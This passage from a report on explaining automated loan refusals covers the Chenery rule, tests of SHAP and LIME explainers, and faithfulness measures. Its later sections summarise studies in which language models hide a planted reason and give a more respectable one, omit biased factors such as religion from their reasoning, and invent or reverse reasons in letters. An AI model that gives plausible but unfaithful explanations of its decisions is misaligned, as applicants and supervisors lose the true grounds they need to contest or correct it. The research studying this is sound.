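However, nothing in the letter shows that her budget affected the score. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical explainers, with a layer of logical rules to support it. The proposal therefore still uses separate explainers, though the applicant would no longer see their raw output. Górski acknowledges that language models invent facts and that their justifications would be "seemingly convincing".

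Explanations can support justifications more directly when a person makes the decision. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI, even if the explanations don't replicate the model's reasoning. If an explainer highlights a shadow, a radiologist can examine it and form her own view before deciding. When a refusal is automatic, nobody examines anything until after the decision.

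### The rule against later reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) is the source of the rule US courts apply when a public agency thinks of better reasons after it has acted. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. Under the latest plan, those shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers' shares convert like everyone else's. Its stated reason was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

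The Supreme Court held that the courts had established no such rule. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the agency's long experience with reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, and the Court agreed that the Commission had the power to act on it. But it wasn't the reason the Commission had given, so the order could not stand.

The Court had two main reasons for being so strict. Congress had entrusted this judgement to the Commission, and a court that upheld the order on a new ground would be making the judgement itself. Courts also can't review a decision properly without knowing its basis. The Court contrasted this with appeals from lower courts, where a higher court may uphold a correct result reached for the wrong reason, since it could have supplied the right reason itself.

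Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Court was merely making the Commission "use more words". He turned out to be partly right. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule had added four years without changing the result, but it gave the managers a decision whose real grounds they could challenge.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended DACA, which protected from deportation about 700,000 people brought to the country as children. Its only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it. The Court refused to consider these added reasons. It wanted people to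 be able to respond to an agency's reasons in good time, and to be confident that those reasons weren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit. It also didn't want courts and litigants to have to chase "a moving target".

Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, not what an agency's own officials may add. The majority answered that the problem was the timing, regardless of who was speaking. Eidelson, who had co-written a brief for one group of challengers, defended the Court's refusal in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

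The Court still allowed agencies to explain more fully later the reasoning they had used at the time. A separate explanation also comes after the decision, and if it accurately recovers what the model did, it is a fuller account of the original grounds. The *Chenery* rule forbids a letter that defends the refusal on grounds the model never used. A public agency can therefore defend a faithful separate explanation more easily than a free-standing justification.

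### Private lenders

The *Chenery* rule doesn't bind banks, and the Court's point about who may exercise a public power doesn't apply to them. A bank chooses its own customers, so a judge who accepts a better reason for one of its refusals hasn't taken over a decision that Congress reserved for the bank. Other legal systems also base the duty to give reasons on public power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in India, public authorities owe reasons for an administrative decision whatever tool assisted them.

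The concerns in *Regents* carry over much better. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her card balance is too high. She pays it down, but the lender refuses her again. When she complains, she learns that the problem was really her income. She has used her money to chase a moving target, and she has good reason to suspect an explanation that appeared only after she complained.

US credit law already has a similar requirement. Regulation B would forbid the letter about the €250 rule if the lender had not actually considered or scored the applicant's budget. But a misleading notice doesn't by itself undo the refusal, whereas an agency's order is invalid if its reasons are rejected. In Europe, a justification alone would also be insufficient for a fully automated refusal, because the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

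A regulator could go further and stop a lender from defending a refusal on any ground missing from its original record. If the lender later found a better ground, it would have to decide again and send a new notice, as the Commission had to. This would depend on good records because, as *Record Sufficiency* points out, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

Timing, however, protects applicants less when software writes the letters. It takes an official months to think of a better reason, but a language model can write one within a second of the score appearing, so the false reason would be in the original record.

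### How a good reason can hide a forbidden one

Suppose 200 people apply to the lender with the €250 rule, and all would have less than €250 left over. Half live in a mostly minority district and half elsewhere. The lender's model uses location and refuses 90 people from the first group and 30 from the second. All 120 get the letter about their budgets. Every figure in it is correct, and the rule is sensible. Yet about 60 of the people from the mostly minority district would have got their loans if the model had treated them like the others.

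None of the letters would reveal this, because the evidence is in the approvals. The lender waived its rule for 70 people in one group and 10 in the other. A faithful explanation of the scores could have shown that location counted against the first group. Replacing that explanation with a justification would remove the clue.

Public bodies have given respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Lawfare describes the case in which Chief Justice Roberts found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, better enforcement of voting rights law, was a pretext. It would have been a good reason if it had been the real one. The judges could tell it was a pretext because the case had brought internal records to light, and a borrower who is refused a loan seldom has such records.

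Górski would require the argument in the letter to be open to supervisors as well as applicants. Supervisors would have to look beyond the letter to catch this lender, checking whether it applied its €250 rule to everyone. If they made it apply the rule to everyone, the rule would settle all 200 of these cases, and the lender would in effect be using an interpretable model for them.

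## Can a separate explanation describe the decision accurately?

Every figure in the letters about the €250 rule was correct, but the lender had given the wrong reason for its refusals. Reporting an explainer's output instead would help only if the explainer had found the factors that raised the score. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders to validate their explainers but did not say how. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to devise tests that a lender could use, and tried them on commercial products. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools for US consumer lending.

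### Testing explainers on real applicants

Blattner and Spiess used records for 2009 to 2017 from one of the three main US credit bureaus. They trained four models to predict serious default within two years, using data on more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs. An XGBoost model and a larger neural network each used all 652 inputs, though even the larger network was tiny by current standards. Four companies also built their own models.

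The researchers then treated a 10 per cent chance of default as the cut-off for refusal, and drew 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model placed above it. For each person, an explainer had to name the four inputs that did most to cause the refusal. Five of the seven companies in the wider study supplied such reasons. The researchers added four versions of free software, making nine sets of reasons, six from SHAP and three from LIME.

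Nobody knew the true reasons for any prediction, so Blattner and Spiess compared the tools with one another and with four inputs picked at random. In a *nearest neighbour test*, they looked for applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of the neighbours too. In a *perturbation test*, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell.

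| Model | Source of the four reasons | Neighbours the model would accept | Change in predicted default risk | Refused applicants who then pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and larger network | SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| XGBoost and larger network | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| XGBoost and larger network | Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
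| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table did far better than LIME, which was only slightly better than chance. The SHAP tools also passed a harder version of the perturbation test, in which changing the inputs a tool named had to lower the predicted risk by more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with them. LIME passed this test a little over half the time.

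The table leaves out two SHAP tools that ranked inputs by the size of their attributions and ignored the sign. On the complex models, between 15 and 24 per cent of their neighbours would have passed. A large negative attribution means an input helped the applicant, so a tool that ignores the sign can list her greatest strength as a reason for refusing her. Whether the ranking uses the sign is a small software setting, and a regulator that approved "SHAP" without specifying it would have approved both versions.

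Even the better tools found reasons that explained only part of a refusal. After the researchers changed all four named inputs, the complex models still refused 87 per cent of the applicants, while the companies' own models passed between 11 and 38 per cent. In a model with hundreds of inputs, four rarely affect the decision much by themselves, and some applicants were far from the cut-off. Blattner and Spiess conclude that one should read the named inputs together with correlated inputs.

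That advice exposes a weakness in the nearest neighbour test. Someone who matches the applicant on payments 60 days late will probably match her on payments 30 days late too. An explainer could therefore name the wrong one of the two and still do well on the test, although US law requires the explanation to name the factor that the lender scored.

### Different tools, different reasons

For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 reasons out of four. For the logistic regression, they agreed on 2.4. Pairs of LIME tools agreed on an average of 0.3 for the complex models, or about one reason for every three applicants.

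*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives one reason why explanation methods disagree. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the deciding model around the case in question, but differ in which altered cases they use and how they penalise errors in the approximation. Two tools can therefore give different reasons for the same decision even when both calculate correctly.

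Allowing for related inputs seems to remove less of the disagreement among good tools than Blattner and Spiess say. They say most of it disappears, but when they grouped inputs by type of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose only from 1.8 to 2.25 reasons out of four. Two lenders using the same model and equally good explainers would still differ on nearly two of the four.

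The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions worked for 80 per cent of applicants and involved an average of eight changes. For XGBoost, they worked for 36 per cent and involved an average of 62 changes. The most successful tool got 98 per cent of applicants accepted by XGBoost, but it proposed 235 changes to each file, too many to be useful advice. A quarter of the changes proposed for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For 37 per cent of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs that the same company had named as reasons for the refusal.

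### How far the results still hold

The percentages are now a poor guide to products on sale. The applications date from 2011 and 2012, the researchers refined their models much less than a lender would, and the companies have had more than three years to change their software. The study also predates pretrained networks such as TabPFN-3. Applicants who narrowly miss a cut-off may be able to gain approval more easily than these 3,000, whom the researchers drew at random from everyone above it.

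The study also does not examine the letter. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could turn the results into reason codes. Even if an explainer had passed every test, the letter could still have described a specific late mortgage payment only as "credit history".

The finding about signs should continue to hold, because it follows from what an attribution means. LIME's difficulty with complex models should also persist, since a straight-line approximation misses more of a sharply curved model. The study also shows that an examiner can detect a bad explainer without knowing the true reasons for any decision. But beating chance is a low standard for a legal notice, and neither test can establish that the four reasons include every principal one.

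In the logistic regression results, SHAP did better than LIME on the nearest neighbour test, but LIME did better on the perturbation test. Which tool was more accurate therefore depends on what the reasons are for.

### Three measures of accuracy

Shanklin and colleagues examine three measures that other researchers had proposed. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of the applicant's file *x*, with a higher score counting towards refusal. *Infidelity* tests whether the attributions φ predict what happens when the file changes:

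$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *I* is a change to the file, and the formula averages the squared error over many such changes. Lower is better. The other two measures need only *R*, the list of reasons named:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

*Sufficiency* measures how much the score falls when the tester keeps only the named factors. Lower is again better, because a small fall means those factors were enough to produce the score. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the score falls when the tester removes only the named factors. Higher is better, because a large fall means the score depended on them.

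Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different explanation does best on each measure. A file with four factors, A to D, scores 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three explainers produce different attributions, and each names the two factors with its largest attributions.

| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
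|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions behind "A and B" predict every single-factor change perfectly, but that pair comes last on both other measures. "B and C" ranks first on sufficiency because those factors alone still score 7, compared with 6 for C and D. "C and D" ranks first on comprehensiveness because removing them leaves a score of 1, whereas removing B and C leaves 5.

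The difference could affect an applicant. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 4, it would refuse her again after she corrected B and C, but accept her after she corrected C and D. If the cut-off is 6.5, B and C alone were enough to get her refused, but C and D alone were not.

The nearest neighbour test resembles sufficiency, since it holds the named inputs fixed and lets the others vary. The perturbation test is closer to comprehensiveness. This difference may be why the two tests ranked SHAP and LIME in opposite orders on the logistic regression.

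Shanklin and colleagues argue that no measure is correct for every purpose, because a list of reasons could mean "these factors were enough to refuse you" or "without these factors you would have done much better". They analyse eight measures and trace their differences to which changes the tester makes to the file, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. An auditor would have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

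This argument is persuasive, but a regulator would still have to choose how to measure faithfulness. A rule that required only a "faithful" explanation would let each lender pick the measure on which its explainer did best. Of the two measures that assess lists of reasons, comprehensiveness seems more useful for a letter meant to help people find consequential errors.

### When the letter names the wrong two reasons

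The procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application, selects the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the letter *N*, with *k* reasons, that has the highest value of

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here *D* is a group of factors that the tester resets to the reference profile's values. The tester records how far the score falls and what share of the letter's reasons were in the group, then repeats this for other groups. A letter does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of the letter's reasons.

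That sounds sensible, but it can select the wrong remedy, as it does for the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example whose short history and high utilisation count only together. With 4 for that joint effect, 3 for late payment and 2.5 for credit checks, she stands 9.5 above the reference profile in log-odds. These are the possible letters with two reasons:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Log-odds from these factors alone | Log-odds left after correcting both |
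|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment and credit checks | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payment and either utilisation or history | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Credit checks and either utilisation or history | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Utilisation and history | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The procedure chooses late payment and credit checks, which also make the best letter by sufficiency. By comprehensiveness, the best letter pairs late payment with either utilisation or history. If the lender refuses anyone more than 3.5 above the reference profile, an applicant who corrected both reasons in her letter would still be at 4, and the lender would refuse her again. If she had corrected late payment and utilisation instead, she would have passed at 2.5.

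Ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve doesn't solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Shapley's rule does better because it attributes half the penalty to each factor.

A lender could handle both cases by checking combinations of corrections as well as single ones. This would require almost no extra computation, because the Wells Fargo procedure already runs the deciding model on every combination of the applicant's and the reference profile's factors. The lender would have all the figures in the table above and would only need to decide which column should determine the letter.

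### The effect of the reference profile

Changing the reference profile can also change the reasons, even when the model, the applicant and the size of the gap stay the same. Suppose the reference profile in that example has high utilisation too. It still scores 0, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history, so the applicant is still 9.5 above it. But she no longer differs from it in utilisation, so short history now receives the full 4 instead of half. The letter now names short history and late payment, and no longer mentions credit checks.

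Both sets of attributions add up to exactly 9.5, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would pass both letters. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that an exact sum shows only that the explainer has accounted for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile near the cut-off for three reasons. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of accepting her, she needs to learn where she fell short of the standard, and one of the two methods in the commentary to Regulation B uses people who barely passed. Their argument rules out the very safe borrower in Nair and colleagues' illustration, but it doesn't settle which of two profiles with the same score to use. The lender still has to decide whether its typical marginal customer has high utilisation.

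The lender also has to choose whether to group fields, which can change how factors rank. Suppose a model adds 6 to an applicant's score only when the applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a short history. If the three fields are calculated separately, each gets 2, so the two card fields total 4. If the lender groups the card fields before the calculation, the group gets 3 and short history gets 3. A late payment worth 3.5 would rank below card use in the first calculation and above it in the second. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender therefore can't, in general, get a group's value by adding up the values that standard software reports for its fields.

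### What one explanation reveals about the model

An explanation can be accurate about one applicant and still reveal very little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how much an observer can learn from a single explanation, even one that an honest explainer calculated perfectly.

The observer begins with a class of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Learning the applicant's score rules out every model that would have scored her differently. Call the models that remain *F*<sub>predict</sub>. The explanation then rules out any of these that would have come with a different explanation, leaving *F*<sub>explain</sub>. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if the remaining class is less flexible:

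$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(F_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

The quantity *R<sub>n</sub>*, called Rademacher complexity, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A coin toss marks each of *n* other applicants as +1 or −1, and the measure depends on how closely the best-fitting model in the class can match those marks with its scores. A class that can match any pattern places no restriction on how the model treats those applicants. If the class can match random marks just as well after the explanation as before, the observer has learned nothing useful about how the model treats them.

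"Your score was above the cut-off" is faithful but fails this test because the applicant already knew it. An invented reason also fails, because it could be given for any model. Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough if the rest could still treat everyone else in almost any way.

The applicant's score and the slope for each input are enough to work out the entire model if it is linear. But if we know only that the model is smooth, we can't use them to determine how it scores anyone else, because it could have those slopes in a tiny region around the applicant and behave quite differently outside it. This limit is relevant to LIME, which approximates such slopes.

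The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP averages over the whole population. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for files that share at least one exact value with hers. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other *n* applicants in a tiny box, small enough to avoid all of her values, and assign each box any score. It can adjust its scores elsewhere to keep the average the same. Her SHAP values are therefore compatible with any treatment of those *n* people.

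This proof assumes that inputs vary so finely that two applicants almost never share a value, but thousands of real borrowers have exactly zero late payments. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be informative when a model gives one score to each cell of a known grid and applicants can fall in any cell. But they give an example in which the inputs always move together, so some cells are empty. SHAP runs the model on those impossible records, and changing the model's scores there can produce any SHAP values without changing any real applicant's score.

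An explanation becomes informative again if the observer knows that the model is simple enough, or if the explainer supplies more information.

| Explanation | Class of models for which it is uninformative | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | All differentiable models | Limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slopes change, or a limit on steepness plus a guarantee that the slopes are stable near the applicant |
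| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | A limit on the depth of the tree |
| Counterfactual giving one accepted profile | Trees of any depth, and all continuous models | A limit on depth, a limit on how quickly the score changes plus the profile's own score, or proof that no smaller change would be enough |
| Rule that holds for most people it covers | Trees of any depth | A limit on depth, or a rule with no exceptions |

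The additions in the last column all make the explanation cover more than isolated points. A lender that writes "we would have accepted you with an income of £45,000" describes the decision on one other file. If it can also prove that no smaller change of any kind would have been enough, the applicant knows that every file closer to theirs would have been refused too. Search tools in practical use don't offer this proof, because they stop when they find a nearby file with the opposite result.

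Knowing that the model has some limit on its complexity may not help much. A credit model that adds up 400 trees of four levels can be rewritten as a single tree of at most 1,600 levels, so the positive result for SHAP covers it in principle. But the proof for a tree with *K* levels uses at least 2^*K* test cases, which is more than a million for 20 levels. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and that practical use would require such a measure.

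### What this means for a refusal letter

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single decisions could be appropriate for regulation, including under the EU's AI Act. For a lender's notice, that conclusion goes further than their theorems support. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves can be as jagged as a decision tree of unlimited depth. Yet for these models, SHAP recovers the exact contribution of each curve compared with its average. A letter based on those values would fail their test for informativeness, but it would be as accurate as one read from a scorecard.

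An explanation can therefore be correct about the applicant but uninformative about the model. If her letter cites six recent credit checks and she had none, she can dispute the record without knowing how the model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They answer that explainers calculate their results from the model's behaviour on other files, so one can't properly judge an explanation in isolation. That is a good reason for a lender to test its explainer across many cases, which it can do because it has the model, but not a reason to think the letter is false.

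The result is more damaging to advice. An applicant who learns that 85 per cent credit utilisation counted against her can't infer that 60 per cent would have been better, because an unrestricted model might treat 60 per cent as worse. If the lender had constrained its model so that higher utilisation never lowered the predicted risk, it could say so in the letter. She would then know that paying down her balance wouldn't hurt her chances as long as nothing else the model uses got worse, but she still wouldn't know whether it would be enough for approval.

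It also limits what a supervisor can learn from the letters. Günther and colleagues note that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. A supervisor who wants to know whether a lender's model penalises older applicants would have to run the model on those applicants' files, however many accurate letters the lender had sent.

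## Do language models report the real reasons?

Few applicants could understand a table of attributions, so some developers have a language model turn it into a letter. Anyone with the attributions can check whether the letter reports them correctly. A lender could also have a language model decide the application and explain its own decision. There would then be no table to check the explanation against, and a regulator would have to decide whether to accept the model's text as the record of its reasons.

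### Turning attributions into prose

Pratama and Tseng added a language model, phi-2, to the credit pipeline they had built from 32,581 loan applications. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They prompted it with the predicted risk, the applicant's details and the four factors with the largest attributions, and asked for two or three sentences on how named factors changed the risk.

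The case they audited concerned a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The pipeline estimated a 94 per cent chance of default. The size of the loan had the largest attribution, nearly three times the next, but phi-2's explanation omitted it. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the high risk, though all three had lowered the predicted risk. Age wasn't one of the four factors listed in the prompt. Renting was the only factor the explanation got right.

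A single case can't show how often this happens, especially with such a small model, but it does show that a tightly worded prompt is not a sufficient safeguard. Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2 drew on common assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers are risky. They propose that software check every text before anyone relies on it. The text must name only factors that the prompt supplied, give each the same direction as the attribution, and include the largest factor. If the text fails, the lender would use a fixed template. Phi-2's text would have failed all three checks.

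A letter could pass all of these checks even if the attributions it faithfully reports are doubtful. Pratama and Tseng averaged the results of SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors, but the rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, with 8 of the 28 possible pairs in the opposite order. LIME's top factor came eleventh under SHAP.

Stronger language models do much better. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain 400 unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four public datasets on credit, employment, school and law school. The prompt gave each model the person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, whether they counted for or against the person. A sixth model then extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the prompt.

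| Writer | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct | Direction correct, credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

Even at the best rate, with 1.4 per cent of directions wrong, between 1.4 and 4.2 per cent of letters would contain at least one wrong direction if each letter gave three. A lender that refused 100,000 people would send at least 1,400 letters with such an error. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a lender that keeps applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model.

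In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the writer presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" sometimes lowered the predicted risk, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. A writer that replaces strange attributions with plausible ones removes the evidence that the deciding model has learned something strange. Such a writer might well have told the applicant with the 24-year credit file that her history was too short.

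A refusal letter needs only the factors that counted against the applicant, so a lender could avoid most of these errors by leaving the favourable factors out of the prompt. Cases where all the top factors are favourable are harder. For a third of the students, all three top factors pointed towards passing, and two of the models invented risks, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

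### Who gets the worse explanations

These errors affect women more than men. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated longer experience with stability. About half the women had one to five years' experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly told 70 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women whether the most important factor counted for or against them. Hiding employees' sex from GPT-4o mini would not fix this, because the error comes from their years of experience.

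Van den Bulck and colleagues found no accuracy gaps between groups in the texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models. But Claude gave some groups less explanation. When the prompt disclosed law school applicants' race, Claude added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to 38 per cent of its texts for non-white applicants and 12 per cent of those for white applicants. The texts had a 250-word limit, so the disclaimers displaced other material. Texts for non-white applicants mentioned 15 per cent of the less important factors, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt withheld race.

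When race, sex and similar characteristics were withheld, neither of the two expensive models showed a significant gap between groups, though samples of 100 could miss small gaps. A regulator could therefore let a language model write the letter, provided that the attributions remain the record and the lender checks each letter against them. Unlike Kim and Lee's translator, which had to preserve only the solver's answer, the model writing the letter must also preserve the reasons, and software can test whether it does.

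### Asking a model why it decided

Many language models write out their reasoning before they make a decision, and any of them will explain the decision if asked afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reason planted in the written reasoning appears in the later explanation.

The researchers used 50 requests with a predictable answer, such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always includes Einstein. Without any interference, the expected item appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists. The researchers then inserted either a hostile or a plausible reason for leaving the item out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. The hostile version said that the model hated humans and must leave Einstein out, while the plausible version said to avoid him because pseudoscientific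 groups had misused his name. When they asked the model why it had omitted the item, they counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Lists still containing the item, hostile reason | Lists still containing the item, plausible reason | Disclosure, hostile reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
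| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave a different and more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat underestimated, because the standard was strict and Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the item was still on the list. Lists of scientists are also very different from loan applications, and all three are open models whose reasoning outsiders can edit.

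Still, the later explanation usually left out the planted sentence, even though it was in the written reasoning and had changed the answer. If a rule had let a lender discard the reasoning and ask for an explanation only when a customer complained, the real reason would have been lost in most of these cases. All three models were also much less likely to disclose the hostile reason than the plausible one. If lending models behave similarly, letters based on their explanations will be least likely to include the reasons a lender would least like to disclose.

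### Factors missing from the written reasoning

Even when a model's reasoning is kept, it can omit a factor that influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. They compared approval rates for pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender. They reported a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

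Five of the seven models approved women 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men, and usually did not cite gender. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of the three also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it refused one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

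These are small average effects, and most applicants would have received the same decision either way. But for the applicant in that pair, the sentence about religion made the difference between refusal and approval. The debt ratio was accurate and a respectable ground for refusal, so neither the applicant nor a supervisor reading the reasoning would have had cause for suspicion. A lender that copied the debt ratio into the notice would have left out a reason that was both principal and illegal under US credit law.

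The mention of a factor in a model's reasoning doesn't show whether it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, and in loan cases it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Only a comparison of its decisions across applicants with different demographic details could show whether those details affected the outcome.

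### Answers that come before the reasoning

Written reasoning would be a better record of a model's reasons if the model needed it to reach the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, and used it to predict the model's eventual yes-or-no answer. On questions about sport, social behaviour and historical anachronisms, the predictions had an AUC above 0.9 in all but one case, and often close to 1. On logic puzzles, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also helped the models most on the logic puzzles, which suggests that they worked out more of the answer as they wrote than they did on the other questions.

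Cox and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer. The models often supported the new answer with invented facts. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the change, it judged the sentence plausible and gave as its reason that Messi is a basketball player.

Larger models show a similar dependence on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, two reasoning models had settled on an answer well before a reader could tell from their written reasoning what it would be. On a harder set of science questions, the answer formed more gradually. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each written step was necessary to the answer in 16 leading models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained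 to reason through reinforcement learning, between 74 and 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions.

This is compatible with the experiment on planted reasons, in which changing the reasoning did change the answer, because Cox and colleagues found both effects in the same models. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on anachronisms, the task where the models needed reasoning least. A model can thus follow reasoning that someone gives it, even if it would normally have reached its answer without any. If an auditor edits the reasoning and the decision changes, this does not show that the original reasoning produced the original decision.

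None of these experiments used credit decisions. Judging a short application form is probably closer to answering an easy question than to solving a logic puzzle, so a capable model may often decide immediately. The reasons it writes could still be true, just as a loan officer who sees immediately that an applicant's debts exceed their income can say so afterwards. But reasoning that played no part in the decision is a separate explanation, even if the deciding model wrote it, and needs the same testing as any other. Tests on other tasks can't replace that testing, because o4-mini's results changed so much with the subject.

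### Does a different model explain better?

The evidence for self-explanations is better when the question is whether they are useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, on data such as patients' records and people's incomes. Each model made a decision and explained it. Another model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. With *A* as the share of correct predictions, the score was

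$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor gets 80 per cent right without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 30 per cent of the errors. The measured reductions ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and even for the leading commercial models the rate was about 6 to 9 per cent. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average of this kind may not give enough assurance where safety depends on each case. The same concern applies to refusal letters, because accurate letters to other applicants don't help someone who receives a misleading one.

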